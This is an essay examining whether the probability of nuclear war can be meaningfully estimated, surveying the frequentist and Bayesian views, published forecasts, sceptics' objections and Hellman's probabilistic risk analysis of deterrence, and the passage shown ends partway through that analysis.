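# Can the probability of nuclear war be quantified? The objection, the replies, and the same dispute over AI catastrophe

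## What it means to give nuclear war a probability

The probability of nuclear war is the chance that someone will use nuclear weapons in war within a stated period. Politicians, engineers, political scientists and professional forecasters have put figures on it since the 1960s. Many scholars of nuclear weapons think these figures are meaningless, because no war between nuclear-armed states has ever involved the use of nuclear weapons, so there are no cases to count. Others reply that governments act on some view of the odds anyway and would do better to state it. A similar dispute has since developed over the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe.

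Two well-known estimates concern the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States confronted the Soviet Union over its missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy later told his aide Ted Sorensen that he had thought the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war were between one in three and even. Twenty-six years after the crisis, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the chance of nuclear war at up to one in a hundred. In *Framing the Questions*, the opening chapter of a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory book on assessing nuclear risk, Scouras thinks one could argue for either estimate.

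Some of the gap comes from wording. Kennedy spoke of war, not nuclear war, so his estimate and Bundy's would agree if only 2 or 3 percent of such wars had gone nuclear. Scouras thinks escalation would have been likely, in which case the disagreement is real. The outcome doesn't settle it, because the crisis happened only once and its peaceful ending was only about twice as likely on Bundy's figure as on Kennedy's higher one.

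### Frequencies and degrees of belief

What would make an estimate of the probability of nuclear war right depends on what a probability is. On the frequentist reading, it is how often an event occurs in a long series of similar trials. A die shows a six about one time in six, and anyone can check this by throwing it many times. For an event that can't be repeated at will, a frequentist picks a reference class (the set of past cases that seem relevantly similar) and works out the base rate, which is how often the event occurred in that class.

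Rethink Priorities' 2019 analysis, *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, starts with a base rate. States had used nuclear weapons in one war in the 74 years since the weapons appeared, or about 1.4 percent a year. The analysis then warns against leaning on this figure, mainly because in 1945 the United States was the only country with the bomb and had no retaliation to fear. That seems right, but counting only the years in which at least two rivals had the weapons doesn't help much, because the number of nuclear wars drops to zero. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who has long argued for analysing nuclear risk formally, compares the deterrence era to a coin that had come up tails sixty-six years in a row, and concedes that such a run makes the chance of heads hard to estimate. The base rate is therefore about 1.4 percent or zero depending on which years are counted,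 and the data can't settle that choice.

Treating nuclear attacks as a series, like throws of a die, is also a problem because each attack, and the reaction to it, would change the likelihood of the next. For this reason, Scouras rejects forecasts of the form "two attacks per decade".

On the subjective reading, a probability is a person's degree of belief, which she revises by Bayes's rule as evidence comes in. The event need not belong to any series. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two hypotheses: that the annual probability of nuclear war is 1 percent, and that it is 0.1 percent. Fifty years then pass without a war. That outcome had a chance of about 61 percent (0.99 to the power 50) if the higher rate was true and about 95 percent if the lower was. Bayes's rule multiplies each starting belief by the matching chance and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

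0.5 × 0.61 / (0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39

After half a century of peace, her belief in the higher rate has fallen from 50 percent to 39. Somebody who began at 90 percent would still be at 85. The evidence counts on this reading, but there is so little of it that the result depends mostly on the starting belief. Critics and defenders of subjective estimates disagree about whether anything constrains that belief.

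### Knight and Keynes

The sceptics take most of their vocabulary from economics. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) called measurable uncertainty "risk" and reserved "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot be measured. He distinguished three situations. In a game of dice, the chances can be calculated from the structure of the game. An insurer cannot calculate the chance of a house fire that way, but can count what happened to many roughly similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because his situation is so nearly unique that there are no similar cases to count, so he relies on an estimate. Writers now speak of Knightian uncertainty when an outcome has no well-founded probability, and nuclear war looks much more like the factory decision than like house fires.

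Both sides of the nuclear argument can find support in Knight, who was less absolute than the term "Knightian uncertainty" suggests. He allowed that nothing in experience is wholly unique, so any event can be placed in a class if similarity is defined loosely enough, and insurable hazards and one-off judgements differ in degree. He also insisted that people who face one-off choices form estimates, express them as ratios, and act on them. He wrote that when only a single case is at issue, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct. But he rejected talk of an objective probability that a one-off judgement is correct, which he called "meaningless and fatally misleading".

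In *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his book of the year before, Keynes (1937) used war to explain what he meant by uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. The prospect of a European war is uncertain, and so is the price of copper twenty years ahead. He saw no scientific basis for any calculable probability on such matters: "We simply do not know." But people have to act, he argued, so they behave exactly as they would if they had added up all the prospects, each multiplied by its probability. To do this they rely on conventions. They assume that the present is a good guide to the future, trust prevailing opinion to have summed things up correctly, and copy the majority. Keynes thought these conventions had such a flimsy basis that they were liable to sudden and violent change.

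War came thirty-one months after the article appeared, which shows that an event need not be remote even if, as Keynes held, its probability can't be calculated. The war doesn't show that an estimate made in February 1937 would have been useful, just as the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis doesn't prove Bundy right.

### From one year to a century

Analysts usually quote an annual probability, the chance that the event happens within a given year. Small annual figures are easy to wave away, so it helps to see what they add up to. If the annual probability is *p*, the chance of getting through one year without a war is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one war is whatever remains:

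1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a constant risk of 1 percent a year, the probability of at least one nuclear war within a century is about 63 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it is about 9.5 percent. As Scouras points out, any constant risk above zero approaches certainty given enough time. The practical question is how much time, which could be a decade or ten thousand years.

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is unrealistic. If the risk varies, the chance of avoiding war over a period is the product of the chances of avoiding war in each year. A crisis with a one-in-three chance of war, Kennedy's lower figure, then carries about as much risk as forty years at 1 percent a year, while on Bundy's figure the same crisis carries as much risk as one such year. An annual probability is best read as an average over long quiet periods and a few very dangerous weeks, and it may depend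 mostly on the risk assigned to those weeks.

Doubt about *p* also changes the total. For the person evenly split between annual probabilities of 1 percent and 0.1 percent, the probability of nuclear war over a century is about 36 percent, the average of the two century totals. Putting her average annual figure, 0.55 percent, into the formula gives 42 percent, which is too high because each peaceful year makes the lower rate more credible.

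### Which event, and by when

This arithmetic means little until the event is defined. "Nuclear war" can refer to a single detonation, an exchange between two states, or an all-out war that destroys both. Scouras counts any explosion of a nuclear weapon anywhere, deliberate or accidental, other than a test, reasoning that any use might draw in the major nuclear powers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, instead asked 169 forecasters separate questions about nuclear use that kills more than 1,000 people, nuclear catastrophe and human extinction, as described in its *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*

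The choice of outcome can matter more than the choice of expert. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, surveyed experts on the risks they saw in the period to 2100. Rethink Priorities converted the responses to annual probabilities of 0.39 percent for a nuclear war that kills at least a million people, 0.12 percent for one that kills a billion, and 0.011 percent for one that causes human extinction. The first figure is about 35 times the last.

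The table below lists selected published estimates, with the event and period each one covers. The last column converts each estimate to a constant annual probability. Scouras reports Hellman's estimate and the mean from a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar's office. Rethink Priorities reports that survey's median, Sandberg and Bostrom's result, a model by Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler, a poll by the Project for the Study of the 21st Century (PS21), and forecasts from Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments). The latest entry comes from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters.

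| Source | Event | Period | Estimate | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey (2005) | Attack with a nuclear explosion anywhere, by anyone | 10 years | Mean 29%, median 20% | 3.4%, 2.2% |
| Hellman (2008) | Crisis like Cuba that ends in the use of at least one weapon | One year | 0.2% to 1% | 0.2% to 1% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Nuclear war that kills at least 1 million | To 2100 | About 30% | 0.39% |
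| Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) | Inadvertent war between the US and Russia | One year | Median 0.9% (90% interval 0.02% to 7%) | 0.9% |
| PS21 (2015) | Nuclear exchange between the US and Russia | 20 years | Median 4.72% | 0.24% |
| Good Judgment (2018) | Nuclear attack by a state that kills at least one person | To January 2021 | 1% | 0.40% |
| Rethink Priorities (2019) | Any nuclear war; US–Russia war | One year | 1.1%; 0.38% | 1.1%; 0.38% |
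| Williams and colleagues (2024) | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million | To 2045 | Experts 5%, superforecasters 1% (medians) | 0.24%, 0.05% |

All of these concern the future, but a probability can also be given for the past. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds* puts the expected probability of nuclear war over the historical period it examines above 50 percent.

The annual figures in the table run from 0.05 to 3.4 percent, but much of that spread reflects different events. The question in the Lugar survey, for example, covers a terrorist bomb as well as a war between states. Estimates for the same event also differ widely. For war between the United States and Russia, Rethink Priorities used 0.9 percent from the accident model, 0.24 percent from PS21, and 0.01 percent, which it derived from Good Judgment's forecasts. The highest is ninety times the lowest. Rethink Priorities' own figure of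 0.38 percent equals the average of the three, so it isn't an independent estimate.

### Three different objections

People who object to figures like these may be making any of three claims:

1. No such probability exists.
2. A probability exists, but nobody can know it.
3. Anyone can state a number, but stating it does harm.

The three often appear together. *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, contains versions of all of them. It came out during Russia's war in Ukraine, when published estimates of the chance of Russian nuclear use ranged from 10 to 25 percent.

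To illustrate the claim that no probability exists, Brookings says that nobody in the Kremlin is turning a dial that raises or lowers an objective chance of nuclear use. It also cites Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, who argued that nuclear strikes are too rare to have a frequency and that translating such an event into a probability is meaningless. This objection is very hard to answer if probability means frequency. If it means degree of belief, the objection doesn't apply, as Baum replied to Podvig, because a belief doesn't require a series of past wars. Kennedy and Bundy certainly had such beliefs, but if Podvig is right, neither of them was measuring anything.

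The claim that nobody can know the probability of nuclear war implies that the probability exists. Brookings leans toward this claim when it recommends possibilistic reasoning, which means planning for what could happen without assigning it a probability. It also lets analysts make relative statements, such as that nuclear use is likelier than it was yesterday. Such statements are hard to reconcile with the view that the probability does not exist, because a quantity that does not exist cannot have increased. People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief have to reword "nobody can know the probability" as "no number is better supported than its rivals". Evidence can bear on that version, because we can check whether some methods or people produce better estimates than others.

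The claim about harm is independent of the other two, since an accurate number could still mislead the people who use it. Brookings suspects that some analysts inflate their estimates to press governments into acting. It also says that outside estimates ratchet upward, because each public threat from Moscow raises them, even when it only repeats an earlier one, while private efforts to calm things down go unseen and never lower them. This second point is a charge of bias, so it assumes that some lower figure would be closer to the truth. The suspicion about motives doesn't need that assumption. Testing the claim about harm would require looking at how officials and the public behave when they have a number, and at what they use instead when they don't.

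## The case that the probability of nuclear war cannot be known

Most sceptics, like Podvig, start from the shortage of cases. In Newsweek's *How can we predict a nuclear war*, the statistician Stephen Woodcock agrees that a frequentist probability is meaningless here. He argues that states have used nuclear weapons in war only twice, which is far too small a sample, and that a frequency is a long-run average, but nobody can rerun history.

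These reasons support different conclusions. A small sample supports the claim that nobody can know the probability, because it gives a poor estimate of a frequency that does exist. If history runs only once, however, there is no long-run average to estimate, so the probability doesn't exist in the frequentist sense.

A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the relevant sample is even smaller. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki deliberately, and no conventional war has turned nuclear through miscalculation, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk of that happening in Ukraine. The article concludes that an estimate is not valid without enough cases to produce a probability distribution.

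That standard seems too strict. Under it, nobody in early 1969 could have said that landing on the Moon was more dangerous than landing in Chicago, because nobody had yet landed on the Moon. Scoblic and Mandel (2022), who defended forecasting in an article for CNN, admit that the base rate of nuclear war is zero but point out that the risk obviously isn't. Most sceptics agree that the risk is above zero, and they can't have inferred that from a frequency.

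Podvig (2022) assessed the danger without using a number in *A Russian Nuclear Strike on Ukraine Is Not a Threat*, whose headline continues "At Least Not Yet". Avoiding a number is consistent with his objection to them, but "not yet" suggests that events could make a strike more likely. A belief that gets stronger or weaker with the evidence is roughly what a Bayesian means by a probability, except that it has no number attached.

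In the Brookings commentary, Amy Nelson and Alexander Montgomery accept that frequencies are useless here and argue against the Bayesian reply. They agree that Bayes's rule helps a person adjust her own estimate, but deny that it informs "the actual probability" of Putin's decision. They also say there is no dial in the Kremlin, and if so, it's unclear what the actual probability would be.

An example of Woodcock's shows how a Bayesian can assign a probability to something already settled. Someone flips a coin and nobody looks at it. Because the coin has already landed, a frequentist will say only that it shows heads or it doesn't, but a Bayesian can still believe to a degree of 50 percent that it shows heads. In the same way, an outsider can have a degree of belief about Putin's decision even if Putin has already made it. The coin is an easier case, though, because its two similar sides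 are a good reason to say 50 percent, and nothing about Putin's decision gives a similar reason for any particular number.

### Choosing between rival estimates

Nelson and Montgomery's more serious argument is that there is no way to decide between subjective estimates. Two people with the same information may disagree wildly, perhaps only because they think of different scenarios, and there is no principled way to combine their answers. Nelson told Newsweek that anyone can calculate the probability of anything with a few assumptions, but that for nuclear war the results "just aren't meaningful". This argument supports one version of the claim that the probability cannot be known, which is that no estimate is better supported than any other.

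Their example, the gap between Kennedy's and Bundy's odds for the Cuban crisis, is a poor one because the two men may not have had the same information. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, notes that Kennedy did some of his bargaining without his advisers' knowledge. Disagreement between two people also doesn't show that neither has evidence, since one may have judged the evidence better.

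Later evidence does bear on the disagreement. In 1992, at a conference in Havana, Robert McNamara, who had been Kennedy's defense secretary, learned that the Soviet Union had stationed 40,000 troops in Cuba and not 10,000, as the Americans had believed. He also learned that there had been tactical nuclear weapons on the island, and that for several days the local Soviet commander had controlled them. McNamara concluded that an American invasion would have started a nuclear war with 99 percent probability. Katzenstein mocks the precision of that figure, with some justice, so suppose it was only 50 percent. The chance of nuclear war through an invasion was then half the chance of an invasion:

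P(nuclear war) ≥ P(invasion) × 0.5

Bundy's 1 percent can be right only if the chance of an invasion was no more than 2 percent, yet more than 100,000 American combat troops had assembled in south Florida for a possible one. Unless Kennedy had privately almost ruled out invading, Bundy's figure looks too low. This gives a reason to prefer some estimates to others, though it doesn't show that Kennedy's was right.

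Evidence like this is rare, though, and years without a war separate annual probabilities of 1 percent and 0.1 percent very slowly. Each peaceful year favours the lower rate by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. To favour it by ten to one, the peace has to last *n* years, where

*n* = ln 10 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 254

Competing forecasts can be told apart sooner when the probabilities are larger, but not soon enough to help much. In *Nuclear Risk update October 2022* (2022), the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that Russia would use any type of nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16 percent. Russia didn't use one. Someone who had said 4 percent would have given that outcome a probability 1.14 times as high (0.96/0.84), and it would take about seventeen such years for the ratio to reach ten to one. So Nelson and Montgomery overstate their case when they say that there is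 no way to adjudicate. For annual probabilities below a few percent, it would be fairer to say that peaceful years accumulate too slowly to settle the disagreement in the lifetime of anyone now alive.

They also argue that superforecasters can't get around this, because forecasting teams rely heavily on good base rates. They quote the RAND economist Alain Enthoven, who told an Air Force general, "I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." The remark shows that the general had no experience of nuclear war, but not that all estimates are equally good. Scoblic and Mandel agree that good forecasters often begin with a base rate, but they go on to consider the circumstances in which Russia might attack NATO, so they treat the lack of a useful base rate as a handicap that doesn't rule out making an estimate.

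### Public threats and hidden facts

The ratchet argument concerns how people react to evidence. They raise their estimates of the risk when they hear public threats, but they don't see private restraint. Nelson and Montgomery point out that Russian leaders have good reasons to threaten repeatedly whatever they intend, because they gain bargaining leverage when other countries think Russia is willing to use nuclear weapons. American officials warned Moscow in private and were deliberately vague about those warnings in public.

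People who follow Russia closely offer some support for this. *Russian nuclear intimidation* (Giles, 2023) found that even experienced commentators on nuclear issues at times came to believe that each new threat might signal a real change in Russian policy.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the mistake. An analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a leader is serious about using a nuclear weapon, and that otherwise he is bluffing. A serious leader would issue a threat with probability 0.9, and a bluffer with probability 0.8, because bluffing involves making threats. The first threat should multiply the odds that he is serious by 0.9/0.8, which raises her estimate from 5 percent to 5.6 percent. If he makes nine more threats and she treats each as new evidence, her estimate rises to 15 percent. But if a leader who has made one threat would repeat it whether he was serious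 or bluffing, the repetitions are not evidence of either, and her estimate should stay at 5.6 percent.

She should also count the absence of visible preparations as evidence. Suppose a serious leader would have visibly readied his weapons by now half the time, and a bluffer one time in twenty. Seeing no preparations then multiplies her odds by 0.5/0.95 and lowers her probability to 3 percent, below where she started. Analysts reasoned this way during the war. Malcolm Chalmers of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said in Newsweek's *Vladimir Putin's Ukraine Nuclear Threats Create Dangerous Guessing Game* (2022) that there was little public sign that Russia had put its nuclear forces on operational alert, and called the immediate threat "very low indeed".

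So the ratchet is a bias, and analysts who know about it can try to correct it. Chatham House's *Outlook and recommendations* (2023) says that the West must recognise and adjust for Russia's success in distorting Western perceptions of nuclear danger. Some forecasters may have had little to correct. In March 2022, Samotsvety put the chance of a nuclear strike on London at about 0.01 percent for the next month. In October, after Russia had annexed four Ukrainian regions and Putin had made further threats, the group put it at about 0.02 percent for the next one to three months. Its estimate of the monthly risk had at most doubled, and may have fallen. This is one group on two dates, so it shows only that the ratchet isn't inevitable.

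The Cuban missile crisis suggests that hidden facts can make the danger either lower or higher than it looks from outside. Nelson and Montgomery assume that what outsiders can't see is mostly restraint, so that estimates come out too high. Some of what the public couldn't see in October 1962 was indeed reassuring, such as Kennedy's private commitment to remove American missiles from Turkey. But the tactical weapons, which McNamara didn't know about, made the crisis more dangerous than anyone in Washington realised. An analyst who lowered her estimate that week to allow for hidden restraint would have moved it the wrong way, at least where an invasion was concerned. If she can't tell which way to correct, the argument from hidden information is stronger than Nelson and Montgomery's version, but it no longer shows that the published estimates are too high.

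### The objection to risk reduction

Governments that can't agree on disarmament often try to agree on reducing risk, by jointly identifying the ways someone might use a nuclear weapon and then blocking them. Pelopidas and Egeland (2024) reject this programme in *The false promise of nuclear risk reduction*. They deny that governments can derive safety measures from risk analysis, though they don't oppose particular measures, such as electronic locks on warheads or better crisis communications. They summarise their reasons in *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us* on OUPblog.

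They argue first that risk analysis takes more knowledge and foresight than anyone can have about a field so secretive and unpredictable. They draw on two ideas from the study of accidents. A normal accident results from interactions among the parts of a complicated, tightly connected system, and such a system will produce one sooner or later. An epistemic accident happens because a belief the designers had good reason to hold turns out to be false. Katzenstein describes the kind of interaction that causes normal accidents, from the last day of the Cuban crisis, when radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba about to hit Tampa. Someone had loaded a test tape that simulated a launch just as a satellite came over the horizon. An analyst listing possible routes to nuclear war in 1961 is unlikely to have thought of this combination.

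This is a good reason to think that any total reached by adding up the known routes is too low, since a missing route can only add to the risk. Pelopidas and Egeland have shown that nobody can know the full probability, but not that nobody can know anything about its size.

They also think that talk of risk does harm by making people overconfident, because it encourages them to see nuclear arsenals as something they can manage. Their main example is Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work shaped American nuclear strategy. In Katzenstein's account, when the Cuban crisis broke, Schelling was exuberant about Khrushchev's coming humiliation and couldn't understand why the president and his circle were so anxious. Soon afterwards the director Stanley Kubrick came to see him about a film on how a nuclear war might plausibly start, which became *Dr. Strangelove*. Schelling told him that he couldn't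 think of a plausible way.

Schelling was certainly overconfident, but it's less clear that estimating a probability made him so. On Katzenstein's account, Schelling's confidence came from the theory that nuclear wars result from decisions, and that nobody would choose a war whose losses would so far exceed its gains. Someone who sees no plausible path to war might become more cautious if he had to write down a number, since few people would write down zero. Kennedy put the odds of war very high, and he was among those who worried. Pelopidas and Egeland also say that leading figures in the risk reduction school "systematically underestimated the chances of disaster", which is an odd claim if nobody can measure those chances. They could say instead that these figures had no good grounds for their confidence, which seems true of Schelling.

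Their remaining argument is that risk reduction can justify almost anything. Its advocates have used it to call for deep cuts in stockpiles, but also for new nuclear weapons and a return to explosive testing. As long as the risk can't be measured, OUPblog argues, risk analysis can't settle which of them is right, and nobody can hold the leaders of nuclear states to account. This is hard to answer, because the two camps disagree about which policy makes war less likely. A government choosing between cutting the stockpile and testing new warheads on grounds of risk needs to know that, even if it doesn't need to know the total risk.

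But Pelopidas and Egeland's alternative has the same weakness. They advise supporters of disarmament to appeal to explicit moral commitments or to a general ethic of restraint, and to campaign directly for measures such as hotlines and no-first-use pledges. A government that wants to resume testing can also call that responsible and restrained. And presumably the main reason to want a hotline is that it makes war less likely. Pelopidas and Egeland themselves allow that some measures may reduce risk "in an objective sense", so they still make judgements of risk.

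Tom Vaughan, a researcher on nuclear politics at Aberystwyth University, told Newsweek that whatever the probability of general nuclear war is put at, it is too high to be acceptable. He may well be right, but abolition would also leave some risk, because states could rebuild their weapons. Anyone who argues for abolition on these grounds still has to judge that it would leave less risk.

### Threats that leave something to chance

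States create some of the risk of nuclear war on purpose. In this it differs from the risk of a reactor accident, which an engineer can reduce while giving up little except money. A threat to start a nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is a threat to commit suicide, so it isn't believable. Schelling's solution was for a state to do things that might lead to war without anyone choosing it, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". According to Weiner (2023), American military strategy and standard academic texts usually describe deterrence in this way.

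Schelling compared the situation to two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, but either can step closer to the edge or dance on loose gravel until the one who minds the danger more gives in. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) argues that this picture leaves out the decision that someone must still make. Leaders don't control every incident, but they choose how to respond to it. They may overreact to an accident, lose their temper after a humiliation, or misread what the other side's forces are doing, and under stress they may take a step they had never planned.

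If this is right, the person with the best access to the facts doesn't know what he would do. This may be the best argument that nobody can know the probability of nuclear war, because better intelligence couldn't reveal a decision he hasn't made yet.

The argument from strategic choice is slightly weaker than it looks, because it partly depends on the argument from rarity. Pollsters can forecast an election a month ahead, even though many voters don't yet know how they will vote, because there are millions of voters and a long series of past elections. Very few leaders have ever faced a decision to use nuclear weapons, and this shortage of similar choices is what makes a leader's decision so hard to forecast.

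The record also can't settle a disagreement about theory. The political scientist Robert Powell argued that if leaders stay rational and in control, nothing is left to chance, because limited nuclear strikes would remain limited. Only accidents or irrational acts could cause an all-out war. Pauly and McDermott reply that he underrated how far emotion can bring chance into a leader's choice. An analyst who agrees with Powell will think an all-out war much less likely than one who agrees with Pauly and McDermott, and eighty years without a nuclear war fits either view. Rethinking Security's *The dangerous logic of Europeanizing nuclear deterrence* (2026), which is hostile to deterrence, says that nobody can test deterrence theory and that the absence of war doesn't prove deterrence works. This is as much a problem for supporters of deterrence as for forecasters, because a government that relies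 on deterrence is relying on the risk being low.

Supporters of deterrence have a further reason not to call these probabilities meaningless. Schelling's strategy works only if the other side has some idea of the odds. Suppose a leader would lose 1 unit by backing down, 1,000 if there were a war, and nothing if he stood firm and there were no war. He should stand firm only while he thinks the chance of war is below 1 in 1,000. A threat to raise the risk can't influence him unless he has at least a rough degree of belief about the chance of war and acts on it.

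Leaders may not weigh probabilities in a crisis. Schelling wrote that the uncertainty could come from "processes that we do not entirely understand", which sounds more like Knight's uncertainty than like the known odds of dice. Katzenstein thinks many readers missed this and took Schelling's "chance" to mean a measurable risk. He also agrees with the psychologist James Blight, who studied the tapes of the Cuban crisis and interviewed participants. Blight concluded that in the most dangerous hours, they stopped trying to manipulate the probability of nuclear war and came to fear its mere possibility. If so, Kennedy's later talk of one-in-three odds may be a poor guide to how he thought at the time. Others could still estimate what a frightened leader would do.

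The strategic argument also suggests that publishing an estimate could do harm. A state that makes nuclear threats wants its opponents to think the risk is high, so an outsider who announces a 20 percent chance of nuclear use may be helping it. Chatham House says Russia achieved a key success when Western governments came to care more about avoiding escalation than about managing it, and links this to slow deliveries of weapons to Ukraine. But Chatham House is criticizing threats and loose talk, not numerical forecasts. A forecaster who says 1 percent while commentators warn that nuclear war is close could make the threats less effective.

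### What is left of the objection

The claim that no such probability exists is still an objection only to probabilities understood as frequencies. The claims that stating a number does harm are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly Schelling's overconfidence and the West's nervousness in 2022, and it isn't clear that a stated number caused either.

A narrower version of the claim that nobody can know still holds. The evidence is consistent with a wide range of annual probabilities, and will be for a very long time. Neither knowing the subject well nor holding high office has done much to prevent mistakes. Katzenstein recalls that experts in the late 1940s would have been astonished to hear that eighty years would pass without another nuclear attack. In 1962, Schelling couldn't see what there was to worry about.

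On this version of the objection, some estimates are still more plausible than others. Katzenstein, who calls the odds of nuclear war incalculable, mentions the forecaster Nate Silver's assumption that a large-scale nuclear war has a probability of about 0.35 percent a year and calls it "not unreasonabl[e]". He would presumably not say the same of 35 percent, because eighty years without such a war would then have been extremely unlikely. It's much harder to say what would be wrong with 0.1 percent or 1 percent, even though a war within a century would be unlikely at the first rate and likely at the second.

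## The case for estimating the probability from precursors and judgement

Some supporters of estimates treat probabilities as degrees of belief. They rely on a theory that Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed between the 1920s and the 1950s, in which a person's choices reveal how strongly she believes something. Someone who thinks 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow has a 30 percent degree of belief in rain. The theory requires a person's degrees of belief to be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. If they don't, someone can sell her a set of bets on which she loses money whatever happens.

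It is incoherent to give every unprecedented event a 50/50 chance, as some people do because nobody knows the real chance. In *Wiblin, Probability, and Nuclear War*, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, asks them for the probability of a total nuclear war in the next 100 years, in the 100 years after that, and at least once in the whole 200 years. They have to say 50/50 each time, which he calls a contradiction.

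All three answers can be right only if a war in either century guarantees a war in the other, which nobody believes. Now suppose someone also says 50/50 when asked the chance of a war in the first century and none in the second. His answers then contradict each other. He must think $50 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a war in the first century and none in the second. He would also pay $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a war in the second century. Together, the two tickets pay $100 exactly when there is a war in either century, yet he would sell a ticket on that for $50. He has paid $100 and taken in $50, and any winnings only cover what he owes on the ticket he sold, so he loses $50 whatever happens. Nobody could collect after a total nuclear war, but the bets still show that his beliefs are inconsistent.

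This argument refutes the 50/50 answer, but it doesn't apply to people like Podvig, who decline to give any number and so have named no prices. Coherence also doesn't help to choose between estimates. A person can coherently put the annual probability at 1 percent or at 0.001 percent, as long as her figures for longer periods match.

In *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, the statistician Spencer Graves (2019) recounts being told that his figures were rank speculation. He replied that refusing to speculate is "behaviorally equivalent to saying that the probability is negligible". That fits someone who refuses and carries on as before, but Pelopidas and Egeland refuse to measure the risk and still campaign against nuclear weapons. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, written for a National Academies study of nuclear risk, asks whether a country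 can responsibly bet its existence on a strategy whose risk of failing is totally unknown. He treats an unknown risk as a reason for alarm. Since people who refuse to estimate the risk can either ignore it or be alarmed by it, refusing probably doesn't commit them to an implicit estimate.

### From a burst tyre to a crash

To support one number over another, risk analysts use evidence about events that fell short of the catastrophe. Their main method is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which engineers use for reactors and spacecraft. The analyst lists the sequences of events that could end in an accident. For each sequence, she estimates how often the first event happens and how likely each further step is once the earlier ones have occurred:

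annual rate = rate of initiating events × P(step 2) × P(step 3) × …

She then adds up the rates for all the sequences. She can multiply the probabilities even if the steps aren't independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The difficulty is finding the right values.

Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* illustrates the method with Concorde. The supersonic airliner had no fatal crashes until July 2000, when a tyre burst on some debris, the pieces ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde's tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. For the last two steps, an analyst could have used data on fuel leaks and fires from other aircraft. Hellman thinks such an analysis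 might well have led to the fleet being grounded before the crash.

He chose the example knowing that the aircraft later crashed. A fair test of the method would also include aircraft whose early failures looked just as alarming but which never crashed. Still, the example shows that a record with no accidents can contain evidence of danger. Hellman applies the same idea to his run of coin tosses that all came up tails. If one of the coins teetered on its edge before falling, heads is more likely to come up some day. He counts the Cuban missile crisis as one such toss.

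### Hellman's chain

In his 2008 paper, *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*, Hellman found it striking that nobody had analysed the risk of deterrence before. He later explained his calculation to students in Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. He was working alone, so he considered only crises over Cuba to keep the task small. The table below gives his inputs and the annual figure after each step. The last column shows the effect of making the low end of one input ten times smaller.

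| Step | Hellman's input | Basis | Annual figure so far | With 1% to 50% at the third step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a crisis over Cuba | 3 in 50 years | History | 6% | 6% |
| The event leads to a major crisis | 1 in 3 | History | 2% | 2% |
| The crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | Judgement | 0.2% to 1% | 0.02% to 1% |
| That use leads to full-scale war | 10% to 50% | Judgement | 0.02% to 0.5% | 0.002% to 0.5% |

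The three events were the American missiles that went to Turkey from 1961, Ronald Reagan's threat in the 1980s to restore the naval blockade of Cuba, and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Only the first led to a major crisis. It hardly matters that Hellman counted three, because the number cancels out:

3/50 × 1/3 = 1/50

If Hellman had found thirty such events, his estimate would still have been one crisis in fifty years. He later merged the two steps into one, reasoning that fewer inputs leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

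The 2 percent comes from history, but from only one crisis in fifty years. If crises arrive at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05 to 11 percent a year. Hellman calls his result a lower bound because he left out every route to war that doesn't start with Cuba. That seems doubtful, because Cuba is where the worst crisis happened. Someone who had picked one flashpoint to watch in 1960 would probably have counted no crisis of that size. The 2 percent makes more sense as a rough rate for such crises anywhere in the world, in which case leaving out other places doesn't make it too low.

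Hellman had no history to use for the third step, so he turned to what participants in the Cuban crisis had thought. Kennedy's odds were at the high end, along with McNamara's fear that he "might never live to see another Saturday night". Bundy's estimate was only 1 percent, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, recalled that he and others hadn't seen any real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman accepts that these statements support a range of 1 to 50 percent, but he used 10 to 50 percent.

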